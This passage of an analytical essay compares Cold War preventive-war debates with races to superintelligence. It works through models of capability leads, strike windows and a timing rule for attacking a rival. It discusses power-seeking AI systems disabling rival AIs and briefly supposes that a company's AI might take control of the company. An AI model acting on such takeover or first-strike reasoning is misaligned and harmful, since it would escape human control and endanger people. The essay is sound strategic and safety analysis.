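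Kennedy seems to have had few objections in principle. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, recalled him musing that an "anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese facilities. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be prepared to act. In April the Joint Chiefs sent back a list of options, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the American bomber force for years, called the overt use of force unrealistic. He reasoned that even if China signed a test ban under pressure, nothing would guarantee that it would comply. He also warned that acting without Soviet cooperation could bring retaliation and escalation.

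Kennedy therefore wanted the Soviet Union as a partner. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. The Americans went on planning without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids, and Kennedy asked him whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men that far into China would be shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites instead, a proposal that was apparently not pursued.

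By then Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had started to question whether the threat justified any of this. In a study he circulated in October 1963, he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not alter the balance of power in Asia. China would remain exposed to American attack but could not do comparable damage to the United States, and this would keep it cautious. In April 1964 he assessed the means of attack and judged American air strikes the most capable option, but thought complete destruction would take too many sorties. He warned that the United States might not know about every target, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that success would gain only four or five years before China rebuilt, probably underground.

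His concern about the targets was justified. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. China was actually using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson himself described as incomplete and possibly impossible to complete. The plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium that January, so a raid that destroyed only Baotou could have left China with the material for its bomb.

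On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's top advisers decided that it would be better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. The advisers left open attacking China's nuclear facilities if war broke out for other reasons, and considered one more approach to Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons were of no importance against either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

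The United States had enough weapons to attack, and it knew that time was short. By mid-September the head of the CIA was telling NATO allies to expect a Chinese test within sixty days. That leaves two explanations for the decision not to attack. One is that Washington had stopped expecting the Chinese bomb to change much. The other is the political cost of an unprovoked attack a few weeks before an election in which Johnson was presenting himself as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson think both mattered, along with Johnson's strong wish to avoid a war with China. They say we cannot know what Kennedy would have done. He was assassinated before the study of military action was finished, and he probably never saw the earlier one.

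They also judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China did not use its new weapons to launch a wave of aggression, so the officials who predicted that it would be cautious were right and Kennedy's worst fears were wrong. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it shows that a declining side can greatly overestimate what it will lose by waiting.

### The expected shift and the time it takes

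Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given. In both of these cases, though, the rival chose to build the bomb, and the United States had poor information when deciding what to do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models this kind of situation, in which one state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and its opponent decides whether to strike before the investment pays off.

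As in Fearon's model, a strike makes sense only if the expected shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. For a given shift, stronger evidence that the rival is arming makes a strike more attractive. But if the rival's investment is perfectly visible, there should be no war, because a rival that expects to provoke an attack will not arm. War becomes a risk when the rival might finish arming before it is detected. Its opponent may then strike on inconclusive evidence, perhaps against a state that is not arming.

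The United States had good evidence that the Soviet Union and later China were trying to build a bomb, though not of how far they had got. In 1945–49 it expected a large shift in power, but also heavy losses from a preventive war, possibly including Europe. In 1964 a limited raid on China would have brought smaller losses, but officials had come to expect a smaller shift. Both countries went ahead with their programmes, which fits the model if they thought an American attack unlikely, although prestige and fear of the United States gave them reasons to take the risk anyway.

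The slow shift in power also helped keep the peace, as the strike condition from Fearon's model implies. Suppose that in 1945 the United States had a 60% chance of winning a preventive war, that its losses from fighting would have equaled half the value of everything at stake, and that in four years the Soviet Union would be able to take everything without a fight. The American war value would have been 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. At a discount rate of 5% a year, holding everything at stake for those four years would have been worth about 0.18 of the value of holding it forever. Waiting would have been better if the United States could keep a little over 56% of those four years' benefits, even if it expected to have nothing afterwards. Had the shift taken ten days, as in the AI example, those benefits would have been worth almost nothing, and attacking would have been better.

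If the cost of war had been 0.25 instead of 0.50, the value of war would have been 0.35, and four years of peace could not have made up for losing everything. But the United States actually faced a much smaller loss, because its own growing arsenal meant that the Soviet Union could not simply dictate terms after 1949.

### From four years to three weeks

A government in an AI race with a 21-day lead would have much less time to change its mind than the Kennedy administration had. Fifteen months passed between Kennedy's first instructions to the CIA and Robert Johnson's study of military action, and in that time officials discovered that an attack would be harder and less useful than they had assumed. Governments could do some of this analysis before a race reached its last weeks, but an estimate of what a rival's system could do, and which data centres it was running in, might be out of date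 before officials read it.

Atomic weapons also accumulated slowly. National Security Council estimates from April 1950 put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, the year Nitze's team considered most dangerous. The United States therefore lost little military advantage by missing the first Soviet test. By contrast, a rival that had finished training a superintelligence could start running many copies at once, limited mainly by its computers. If the leader learned of this three weeks late, it might already face a rival able to defend itself or strike back.

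An atomic bomb does not help to design the next one, so the 1940s had no equivalent of the feedback loop that could drive a fast takeoff. The American arsenal grew only as fast as reactors could produce plutonium and workers could assemble weapons. The Soviet Union could accept being behind because the American lead did not threaten to become decisive within days. A rival in a fast takeoff could not count on having that time, and would have a stronger motive to attack first than Stalin had.

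The most important difference from the superintelligence case may be that the nuclear monopoly was not enough to win a war. If a handful of bombs could have disarmed the Soviet Union with few losses, NSC 68's military arguments against preventive war would have disappeared, leaving only the moral and political ones. A cyberattack by a superintelligence might come closer to disarming a rival this easily. It would still be risky if the rival had some other way to do great harm, as the Soviet Union did with its army in Europe. Nuclear weapons might give a rival that ability, if they survive advances in AI.

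Similar intelligence failures seem likely in a race to superintelligence. If a leader with a 21-day lead made an error as large in proportion as the CIA's in 1949, it would still expect its lead to last almost three more weeks on the day its rival caught up. American satellites eventually photographed a tower at China's test site, but a training run has no such visible last step. A leader might also assume that its rival was following the leader's own path and watch the wrong project, as the analysts looking for plutonium did.

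The political restraint on preventive strikes may not carry over to a race for superintelligence. Robert Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible way to attack China's nuclear facilities, provided the United States could dissociate itself from it. But hundreds of bombers or commandos are hard to disguise. Software sabotage would be much easier to deny, and if the rival were only weeks behind, the public might not learn of it until the balance of power had changed.

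## From weeks of lead to a capability gap: Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without gaining a decisive advantage. Whether a superintelligence could gain one in three weeks depends on how much changes in that time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that in past technology races the nearest follower was usually months to years behind the frontrunner. He argued that if takeoff takes much less time than that, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes much longer, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. At intermediate speeds, either outcome is possible.

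Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives his reasons. He expected the effort going into AI to increase as systems approached human level, because these systems would attract interest and money. After a crossover point, most of the effort would come from the AI itself. He also expected AI to become easier to improve.

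Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. So a leader would find it hard to pull away until its own systems did most of its research.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already considered the military consequences. Shulman (2011) thought that rivals only a few months behind might lag by many technological generations until they had their own intelligence explosions. He argued that a gap that large was much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leading power safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

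### A small lead in a slow takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one AI project might get far enough ahead to dominate even without an overnight explosion in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no project could dominate, because others would always be close behind and could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

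He compared the military strength of states using chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He estimated that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had a 400-point advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought fighter planes could shoot down planes built 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough for that advantage, if any country had been able to keep one. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 3 to 0.3 years.

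Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. England failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but a single company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A leading AI company could also live on investors' money for years without selling products that others might copy.

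Kokotajlo admitted he was no historian, and one of his examples contains an arithmetic error. He equates a lead that has shrunk to six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed it would equal 5 to 50 years. The error matters because 5 years is well short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

A lead of 21 days would equal only about seven months to six years on the same scale. It would equal 30 years only if progress were more than 500 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. So even if Kokotajlo was right, his argument would not imply that a three-week lead is decisive in a slow takeoff.

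### The mistake

In early 2021, Kokotajlo recommended leaving his essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019. He explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 210 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project discovers 10 ideas a day. The rival is 21 days behind. If both projects speed up to 100 ideas a day, the leader still has 210 extra ideas, but the rival now needs about two days to match them. To stay 21 days ahead, the leader would need 2,100 extra ideas.

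Kokotajlo compares the two projects, if each relies entirely on its own discoveries, to identical cars accelerating one after the other up a ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

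He still believed that the lead a project needs gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He gave up the claim that a project could easily hold a lead for several years. When a reader objected that the essay's main claim had survived, he agreed that a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. It is harder for anyone to stay far ahead when research is more widely spread. He thought research would probably be concentrated enough if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

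Another reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would probably use that lead. But the same lead can be a large advantage or a small one. If the leader has 1,210 ideas and the rival has 1,000, the leader has 21% more. After both absorb another 10,000 public ideas, the leader has only about 2% more. It could still win a war if one of its 210 secret ideas were a way to shut down the rival's computers, but if power depends on overall ability, it has lost most of its advantage.

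### Converting 21 days into a ratio

Suppose that both projects hoard all their discoveries and follow the same path, with the rival always 21 days behind. The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is 2^(lead/doubling time).

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
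| Four months | 1.13 |
| One month | 1.6 |
| One week | 8 |
| Two days | about 1,450 |

A steady rate, however fast, leaves this ratio unchanged. A leader that is 8 times as capable today will still be 8 times as capable next month. If power depends on the ratio, neither side is declining, so neither has a preventive motive to strike. The balance shifts only when the growth rate changes.

An intelligence explosion would change the capability gap that a few weeks' lead produces. A simple equation for the growth is dA/dt = kA^(1+r), where A is capability, k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly the growth rate rises with capability. When r is 0, capability grows at a constant percentage rate. When r is 1, each doubling of capability doubles that rate.

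If r is positive, the equation makes capability infinite on a certain date. Nothing real can become infinite, so growth must depart from the equation before then, but it may describe the weeks leading up to that point. With T days left before the limit date, the leader's capability is proportional to 1/T^(1/r). The rival has T + 21 days left, so the ratio between them is

((T + 21)/T)^(1/r)

With r = 1, the leader is twice as capable as its rival when it has 21 days left, four times with 7 days left and 22 times with one day left. With r = ½, these ratios are squared, so the leader is 484 times as capable one day before the limit. Weaker feedback gives a larger gap because a project with weaker feedback must already be growing faster to reach the limit on the same date.

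Using the leader's current doubling time in the formula for steady growth is therefore misleading. Suppose r = 1 and the leader's capability is now doubling every week. The steady formula gives a ratio of 8, but the leader is only about three times as capable as its rival, because growth was slower during the previous three weeks. The leader is then about ten days from the limit. When one day remains, the ratio will be 22.

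Diminishing returns can make r negative. If r is −½, capability grows with the square of the time elapsed. A 21-day lead then makes the leader 1.6 times as capable as its rival when the leader has been growing for 100 days, and 1.04 times as capable after 1,000 days. The rival never overtakes the leader or shortens the 21-day lead, but the lead matters less over time.

### When the leader stops pulling away

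The most dangerous path may be one where growth accelerates and then levels off. In the table, the leader reaches superintelligence on 1 March, with r = 1 and 21 days left before its limit date. Its capability that day is set to 1. On 21 March it hits a ceiling, perhaps because further progress needs new computers that take months to build. The rival follows the same path 21 days later.

| Date | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
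|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 15 March | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 21 March | 21 | 0.95 | 22 |
| 1 April | 21 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 8 April | 21 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 11 April | 21 | 21 | 1 |

The rival's position gets worse every day until 21 March, after which the leader is the declining side. The leader is four times as capable as the rival on both 15 March and 8 April, but on 15 March its lead is still growing, while on 8 April the rival is three days from catching up.

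The leader might not notice the danger until late. Eleven days after the peak, it is still 11 times as capable as the rival, which is at only 9% of the ceiling. The rival covers the remaining 91% in the next ten days. Neither side would know in advance exactly where the ceiling was, and they could mistake a brief pause in the leader's progress for it.

### How much research might speed up

The most detailed published guesses about speed come from the work behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of a race to superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much faster AI would make the software side of AI research, with computing power for training held fixed. A multiplier of 5 means researchers make as much progress in one week with AI as in five weeks without it. The last column of the table multiplies a 21-day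 lead by the forecast's multipliers.

| Type of AI | Assumed multiplier | Unassisted research in 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the best human coder | 5 | 3.5 months |
| As good as the best human AI researcher | 25 | 1.4 years |
| Vastly better than any human at AI research | 250 | 14 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 115 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland think human researchers working alone would need about 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researcher to AI that is vastly better. A 21-day lead equals 1.4 years of that human-only research at the start of the stretch and 14 years, most of the distance, at the end. The rival therefore falls much further behind in capability while staying 21 days behind on the calendar.

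These are years of software research, not of technology in general, and even 115 of them would not produce new factories. The estimates are also very uncertain. Assuming that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and according to a later note, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. Much of the change came from expecting less help from AI before that point. This suggests that a very fast race is further away, but not that it would be slower once it started.

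Even in *AI 2027*, additional AI labour has limited effects. A system equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, only quadruples the pace of software progress. Later, 300,000 copies of a better system, thinking at about 50 times human speed, raise that multiplier to only about 50, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might involve. AI researchers could choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each one, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Together these multiply to 2,500, but any one would be a remarkable achievement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes a fast takeoff in which China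 is six months ahead when you go to sleep and has starships when you wake up, but he is sceptical that this could happen while computing power is often the bottleneck.

Leads between real projects are also hard to measure. OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model, R1, in January 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider than one month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. In their scenario, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind. If capability doubled every four months, the leader would be 1.7 to 4.8 times as capable as those competitors, whereas a 21-day lead would make it 1.13 times as capable.

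### What stretches and shrinks a lead

The formulas assume that the rival moves exactly as fast as the leader did. But in *AI 2027*, China's leading project, DeepCent, has about half as much computing power as its American competitor by August 2027 and is progressing about half as fast.

In the March example, a rival that goes through the same stages at half the leader's speed reaches the leader's 1 March level on 12 April instead of 22 March. The ratio peaks at 32 instead of 22, and the rival reaches the ceiling on 22 May, 62 days after the leader. If the leader also uses its better systems for research while the rival still has weaker ones, the difference in speed can become self-reinforcing. The American government in the scenario considers going further and giving the leading company its domestic competitors' data centres, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing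 power from 20% to 50%.

Secrecy lengthens a lead by keeping the leader's advances from helping the rival. But Kokotajlo notes in his review that a project that does not sell its innovations loses income and may be overtaken by one that does. A known leader, however, finds it easier to attract talent and investment, and big companies often slow their competitors by lobbying for regulations. The rival can also look for partners. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that coalitions would share AI research well, because much of it depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. That reason would matter less once AI systems did the research.

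Theft can shrink a lead suddenly. In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind in the middle of 2026, steals the leader's best model in February 2027 and is two months behind that August. But the leader's research has sped up so much that China is further behind in research progress. Six months of work at 1.5 times normal speed is worth nine months of unassisted research. If the multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over the last two months, those two months are worth between 20 and 50 months of unassisted research. Kokotajlo's correction still holds, since the lead did shrink on the calendar, but in this scenario most of the acceleration comes from the leader's own systems, not from public research.

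A theft may also take too long to help in a race of weeks. In the scenario, China steals a model of several terabytes, and DeepCent needs about a month to get it running efficiently. The American company then restricts its data connections so that copying the next model would take more than three months. In the March example, a rival that stole a copy on 15 March and could run it immediately would become four times as capable, but six days later the leader's own system would be seven times better than the stolen one. Ideas are much quicker to steal, because many of the scenario's algorithmic secrets are simple enough for a spy to pass on in conversation. A few of them might help a rival with good computers more than an outdated model would.

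A rival can also catch up without stealing anything. DeepSeek appeared to match American models through efficiency gains, despite export controls and at a fraction of the cost. Knowing that something works can also save a follower from dead ends. Diminishing returns help the rival too. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that each type of capability has its own easy discoveries, so a project might race ahead in one area and then stall. The leader could then be far ahead in cyberattack but only slightly ahead in defence, a difference that a single ratio would not show.

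### Leads that last

A lead that disappears in a month poses a different problem from one that keeps growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation report (Sytsma 2026), models the conditions under which an early lead becomes permanent. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that humans can. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely each uses AI, and in the hardware to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the follower, and investment takes time.

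A simplified model, which is not Sytsma's own, illustrates the logic with a single gap. Let g be the logarithm of the leader's income divided by the follower's. Feedback widens g at a rate f, and the spread of technology narrows it at a rate s, so dg/dt = (f − s)g. Suppose the leader starts 13% ahead. If f exceeds s by 0.36 a year, the leader's income will be 100 times the follower's in ten years. If s exceeds f by the same amount, the lead will shrink to about 2% after five years. In this model, a larger initial lead would bring the 100-fold gap sooner if f exceeded s, but it would not cause divergence otherwise.

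Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and summarises the results in an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Between 40% and 60% led to a 100-fold gap in income that was still growing, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In 96% of these cases, better AI directly accelerated further AI progress. In 82 runs the leader became dominant without that loop, nearly always by reinvesting its income in hardware. The percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that any real country will become dominant.

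The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, and the fastest cases took about three years. The economic feedback in this model would therefore have little effect within a three-week race, but it matters more afterwards. A follower that survived the first few weeks might still face years of decline, though a slow decline leaves room for the kind of bargain that Fearon's model rules out when power shifts in days.

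Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once it noticed the gap. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. Slowing the leader's research and limiting its ability to expand prevented dominance in more than 90% of the cases driven by reinvestment, even when the leader was already five times as rich, but in only 12% of the intelligence-explosion cases. This gives a follower that suspects an intelligence explosion another reason to act early, possibly before it has good evidence of one. The model leaves out other countries, alliances and military power, so it does not show how the leader might respond.

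### Capability ratios and chances of winning

How much a 22-fold capability lead improves the leader's chance of winning a war depends on how strongly capability affects the outcome. Economists who study contests often use p = R^m/(R^m + 1), where p is the leader's chance of winning, R is the capability ratio, and m measures the strength of that effect. If m is 1, a ratio of 22 gives the leader a 96% chance. If m is 0.2, it gives only 65%. A ratio of 1.13 also gives 65% if m is 5. A small gap could therefore matter as much as a huge one, depending on m, which nobody can measure beforehand.

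The leader's size matters too. In Grace's reading group, Christiano pointed out that a project with a budget of about a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought that if a company became economically dominant, governments would be more likely to confiscate its assets than it would be to start taking theirs. But he agreed that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a corporation taking control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than fighting it. He thought the corporation's own AI systems would probably have taken control of the corporation first.

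The same ratio may also count for much more in some kinds of conflict than in others. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects cyberwarfare to be one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics. A project that was somewhat better at finding software flaws might break into its rival's computers before the rival could fix those flaws, so m could be high. Occupying a country still requires soldiers and vehicles, so m would be much lower. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But the American monopoly on atomic bombs was not decisive, even though the ratio of American to rival bombs was infinite.

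In the March example, the ratio rises from 2 to 22 in 20 days. If m is 1, the leader's chance of winning rises from 67% to 96%, a shift of 29 points. If m is 0.2, it rises from 53% to 65%, a shift of about 12 points. If a war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes, as in the ten-day example, a 29-point shift would lead the rival to attack no matter which side set the terms. A 12-point shift would lead it to attack if the leader set the terms, as in Fearon's model, but not if the rival did.

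## When the leader can strike and when it should wait: a model of attack, defence and lag

In the March example, the leader's capability advantage peaks on 21 March and is gone by 11 April. The leader can use that advantage against its rival only once it has an attack ready, and the rival can make the attack useless by finishing a defence in time. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this contest as part of asking whether the future will have one dominant superintelligence (a unipolar outcome) or several (a multipolar one). The paper considers AI systems that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves, but the timing would be much the same for projects under human control.

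### Attack time, defence time and lag

In their model, takeoff ends when a system is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. It takes the same time, T, for both sides. The leader then needs a further a days to plan and carry out an attack. The rival begins its takeoff L days after the leader and, once that is over, needs d days to complete a defence. The leader's attack therefore arrives on day T + a, and the rival's defence is ready on day T + L + d. T appears in both, so it drops out, and the leader wins if

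a < L + d

A rival that can build a defence exactly as fast as the leader can build an attack still loses, because it starts L days late.

The simplest version of the model has only two AIs, and both know which one is ahead. The leader attacks and the rival defends, each as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defence and always fails against one that has. The two sides interact only once and cannot bargain.

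In this version, the speed and shape of the takeoff make no difference. Bostrom thought the shape mattered. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, so a leader with a six-month head start finishes three months before its follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom expected this to be decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the shape does not affect the attack time, the defence time or the lag, though they concede that this result depends on a finished defence stopping every attack. The attack time also seems unlikely to stay the same in an accelerating takeoff, because a system that became much more capable while planning its attack would probably finish sooner.

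### A window of 17 days

Suppose the leader's system can start planning on 1 March and needs 14 days to prepare an attack, while the rival is 21 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare its defence. These numbers are illustrations and do not come from the paper. The leader can attack from 15 March. The rival's system can start planning on 22 March and finishes its defence on 1 April. The leader therefore has a strike window of 17 days, the period in which its attack is ready and the rival's defence or means of retaliation is not. When the window closes, the leader is still 11 times as capable as its rival.

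Nobody knows these durations in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to them. The three durations can fall in six orders. In four of these, the attack is shorter than the lag, the defence or both, and the leader is certain to win. In the other two, the attack takes longest, and the leader wins only if the lag and the defence together last longer than the attack. In one example, they assume a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, and give the four winning orders a combined probability of 92%. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

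Under the same method, when the lag averages 21 days, the leader's chance of having a window depends heavily on the attack time. The chance is 98% if the attack takes 14 days on average, 64% if it takes 28 and 31% if it takes 35. These figures assume that all three durations vary around their averages, with a standard deviation of three days for the lag and the defence and seven for the attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks will probably be quicker to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has spent much on them. Their argument comes from cybersecurity. If the defender's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one, there is only a 1% chance that they find the same one, so the attack has a 99% chance of working. Spending more helps the defender. If it has fixed 99 of the 100 flaws, an attacker that finds ten has only a 10% chance of finding the one that remains.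 A superintelligence could presumably search for flaws very thoroughly, so the balance might favour defence later in a takeoff, but this would only help a rival that survived until then.

### What closes the window

Speeding up the rival's defence is not enough if the rival can only begin it once it has its own superintelligence. Even if d were zero, the leader could still strike between 15 and 22 March. To close this window, the rival needs a defence that does not depend on its superintelligence. If its engineers and weaker AI systems could build one in 20 days, starting on 1 March would shorten the window to six days, and starting on 23 February would remove it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such a head start, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws automatically. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,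 likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. However, a defence built by weaker systems might not stop a superintelligence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also propose limiting the resources available to AI systems. This slows attack and defence but does not lengthen the lag. In their example, the attack takes 100 days, the defence 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by a day. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the rival is ready after 126. With the 21-day numbers, however, attack and defence would have to take more than five times as long before the leader could no longer win.

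The rival may also be able to retaliate without superintelligence, for example with nuclear weapons. In a second version of the polarity model, the leader therefore weighs the value of each outcome. It attacks if the average value of success and failure, weighted by their probabilities, is greater than the value of not attacking. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Suppose, with hypothetical values, that winning is worth 1 and not attacking is worth 0.50. A leader that would still have 0.40 after a failed attack needs a chance of success above about 17%. If failure would leave it with −1, the threshold is 75%, and if failure meant nuclear retaliation worth −4, it would be 90%.

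In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI), the editors summarise Fearon's reasons for doubting that a superintelligence could be 90% sure of disarming a nuclear power. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The threat of retaliation works less well against sabotage. The editors also report political scientist Karl Mueller's point that a state may not be able to threaten punishment for an attack if it can't prove who was responsible. A rival might therefore be safe from bombing but still lose its training run to a cyberattack.

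### One dominant AI or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. If each new system had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner would be safe for us 10% of the time, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would share them. They accept that humans could become casualties of long wars between superintelligences, and that readers who think a single winner is safer should reverse their recommendations.

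Having more rivals makes a decisive strike harder, because the leader has to divide its resources between attacks and win all of them. If a third project in the March example is only three days behind, it completes its defence on 14 March, a day before the leader's attack is ready. The leader could then disable the project that is 21 days behind and still face a capable rival. Attacking the rivals would also take longer if their AIs had different weaknesses. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that more projects would make it harder for humanity to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

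They also find that doubt about who is ahead makes every side more cautious. A project that leads by 21 days, but thinks it equally likely that it is 21 days behind, would put its attack's chance of success at 50% instead of 100%. It would also have to worry about an attack already on its way, and would be more inclined to build a defence. They suggest giving each AI less information about its opponents. This contradicts the usual view that better information prevents wars, a difference they attribute to the AIs in their model being unable to make deals. Political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees in the RAND collection. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Which of them is right depends largely on whether the two sides can make a lasting bargain.

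### The waiting rule

The leader in these models attacks as soon as it can or not at all. In the March example, it might do better to wait, because its advantage is still growing on 15 March. A simple rule, separate from the polarity model, describes this choice. Let S(t) be the value to the leader of striking at time t. Let h be the rate at which the window may close, so an h of 0.02 per day means about a 2% chance each day that it closes. Let v be the value the leader can expect once the window has closed.

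If the leader waits for a short time Δt, the window stays open with probability 1 − hΔt, and a strike is then worth S + S′Δt, where S′ is the rate at which the value of striking is rising. With probability hΔt the window closes and the leader gets v. Ignoring terms in Δt², waiting is worth

S + S′Δt − h(S − v)Δt

This is more than S, the value of striking now, if

S′ > h(S − v)

The leader should wait as long as the value of striking rises faster than the expected loss from the window closing. Discounting is too small to matter over a few days.

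Applying the rule to the March example means dropping the assumption that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making the chance of success depend on capability at the time of attack, but do not work this out. As before, let the leader's chance of winning be its share of the two sides' combined capability, and let war reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. Once the rival has a defence, the two sides are evenly matched and expect to split the stakes equally, so v is 0.50.

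On 15 March, the leader is four times as capable as the rival. Its chance of winning is 80%, and S is 0.70. A day later it will be 4.5 times as capable, and S will be about 0.72. If the chance that the window closes that day is 2%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.004, much less than the gain of 0.02, so the leader should wait.

By 28 March, the leader has been at its ceiling for a week and the rival is gaining on it. S is about 0.84 and falling slowly. The rival's defence is due on 1 April but could be ready earlier, so suppose the window now has a 25% chance of closing each day. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.25 × (0.84 − 0.50), or about 0.085 a day, and waiting brings no gain, so a leader that is going to strike at all should do it now.

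If the risk of closure had stayed at 2% a day, the best day to strike would have been 21 March, when S peaks at 0.86. But if the leader learned on 20 March that the rival's defence might be ready soon, and put the risk at 15% a day, it would do better to attack at once, even though the capability gap was still widening. The expected loss from waiting one more day would be 0.048, more than the 0.037 it would gain.

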